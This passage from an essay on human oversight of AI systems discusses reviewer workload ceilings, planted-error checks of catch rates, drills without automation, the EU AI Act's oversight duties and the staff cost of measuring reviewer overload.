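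The ceiling passes the test as long as the company doesn't base it on current practice. If the company had calculated it from the 72 seconds reviewers now spend on each request, the ceiling would have been 1,500 requests a day and the system would never have slowed. The two-minute figure has to come from unhurried reviews, and planted errors can be used to check it. If the team catches 85% of planted errors at 900 requests a day and 55% at 1,500, its capacity lies somewhere between those volumes.

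Reid and colleagues would also let automated rules handle low-risk, easily reversed actions and have people handle those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact. For example, the rules might handle 700 simple requests and leave people 800 that need three minutes each.

| | Before the rules | After the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that people review per day | 1,500 | 800 |
| Time for a proper check | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
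| Hours needed | 50 | 40 |
| Hours available | 30 | 30 |
| Shortage in hours | 20 | 10 |
| Position against a ceiling of 900 requests | 600 over | 100 under |

The rules have halved the shortage, but under the old limit the team now appears to have spare capacity when it is still short. Reid and colleagues avoid this problem by setting a separate limit for each level of risk. For the harder requests here, the right limit is 600 a day. A manager under pressure can still get around these limits by relabelling risky requests as routine, so someone outside the team should check a sample of the labels.

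They add that reviewers need authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools or undo its actions. Otherwise, a reviewer may catch an error but be unable to correct it. A drill can test this too, by timing how long the agent keeps running after someone decides to stop it. For work that passes through several agents, they suggest giving reviewers a finished case and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where a person could have intervened. A reviewer who can't do this with a complete record is unlikely to have followed the work as it happened.

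How well these recommendations work together still needs to be tested in trials. Companies may object that a ceiling slows down agents they bought for speed. A company that finds the delay intolerable has learned what proper checking would cost, and can decide openly whether to pay for it or accept less checking.

### Cases and drills without AI

Reid and colleagues also recommend leaving some decisions to people, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular practice without AI, or rotating staff between assisted and unassisted work. These measures maintain skill and let institutions measure how well people perform on their own, which would be impossible under full automation.

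Colonoscopy shows the drawbacks of reserving some cases for people working without automation. A centre that did 1,000 examinations a year and randomly reserved 10% for doctors working without AI would have only 100 from which to measure their unaided performance. If doctors found adenomas in 28% of those patients, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, too wide to confirm within a year a six-point fall like the one in the Polish study. And if AI raises detection by eight points, as the trials suggest, about eight of the 100 patients would leave with an adenoma that AI would have helped find, which is hard to justify for the sake of a statistic.

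Where the work allows it, it is better for people to decide first and see the AI's answer afterwards. A radiologist can record a reading of a scan and then see what the software marked. The patient benefits from both readings, and the clinic can measure how often radiologists catch problems unaided across all cases, rather than in a one-in-ten sample. This takes longer and is poorly suited to real-time tasks.

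Drills suit tasks that can't be split in this way. A ward could switch off its sensors for two hours, with an extra nurse standing by, and count how many observations ran late, which brings back the old warning signal. The drill has to fall on an ordinary shift, because the result means little if managers announce the date and fill the rota for it. The standby nurse should step in only for safety. Hospitals will want to run these drills rarely, but without them the staff would first be tested when the sensors actually failed.

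### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires measures close to these methods, but not the methods themselves. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of its rules on human oversight, people must be able to watch a high-risk system for anomalies, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret its outputs, and disregard, override or reverse them. Organisations that use such a system must put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor how the system operates, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents. The provider must keep collecting and analysing performance data after selling the system.

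None of these duties limits how much one person may have to check, or requires anyone to measure how often overseers catch errors. Incident reporting doesn't work if staff stay silent, because somebody has to notice the incident. The logs are more promising, because if they record when each case reached a reviewer and when the decision came back, six months of them would show whether review times had fallen. A provider could also set a maximum workload for reviewers in its instructions, which users have to follow, although the Act leaves users free to organise their own staff.

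The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed purposes, which include assessing people's creditworthiness and sorting emergency patients by urgency. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Software development is not on the list, so the rules will probably still not cover most coding agents.

### Does measuring use up the staff it is meant to protect?

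Keeping overload visible can take staff time from other work. A nurse reading old records has less time for patients, and a reviewer checking planted errors has less time to look for real ones. An institution short of checkers could reasonably object to some of these methods. Incident forms that take seven minutes each add work for the busiest people at the busiest moment, and drills and record reviews also need experienced staff.

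The methods differ, however, in how much time they take from front-line staff. Timestamps and effort reports take none, and seeding takes a little. In the loan team of ten, 50 planted applications a month at 36 minutes each would take 30 hours out of about 1,260, or 2.4%. If catches fall in proportion, the bank loses 2.4% of them every month, which adds up to 29% of one month's catches over a year. A fall in the catch rate from 90% to 70% would lose 22% of catches each month. The planted applications therefore make up for the catches they lose if, once a year, they help the bank end a fall of that size about six weeks sooner.

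An institution that saves staff time through automation can use some of it to monitor for overload. The ward whose sensors take over ten hours of work a day could spend 13 hours a month on record reviews and keep more than 95% of the saving. But institutions often budget for the saving before anyone thinks about measurement.

Measurement helps only if someone acts on the result. Otherwise the objection is right, and measuring only makes the shortage worse. One safeguard is to decide on the response in advance, when nobody is under pressure to explain away a bad figure. For example, the bank might agree to stop taking new applications until it has more reviewers whenever the current ones catch fewer than 75% of 50 seeds per month for two consecutive months. A team with a true catch rate of 85% would trigger the rule by chance in about one in a thousand pairs of consecutive months. A team whose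 rate had slipped to 65% would trigger it within the first two months at that rate about 87% of the time.
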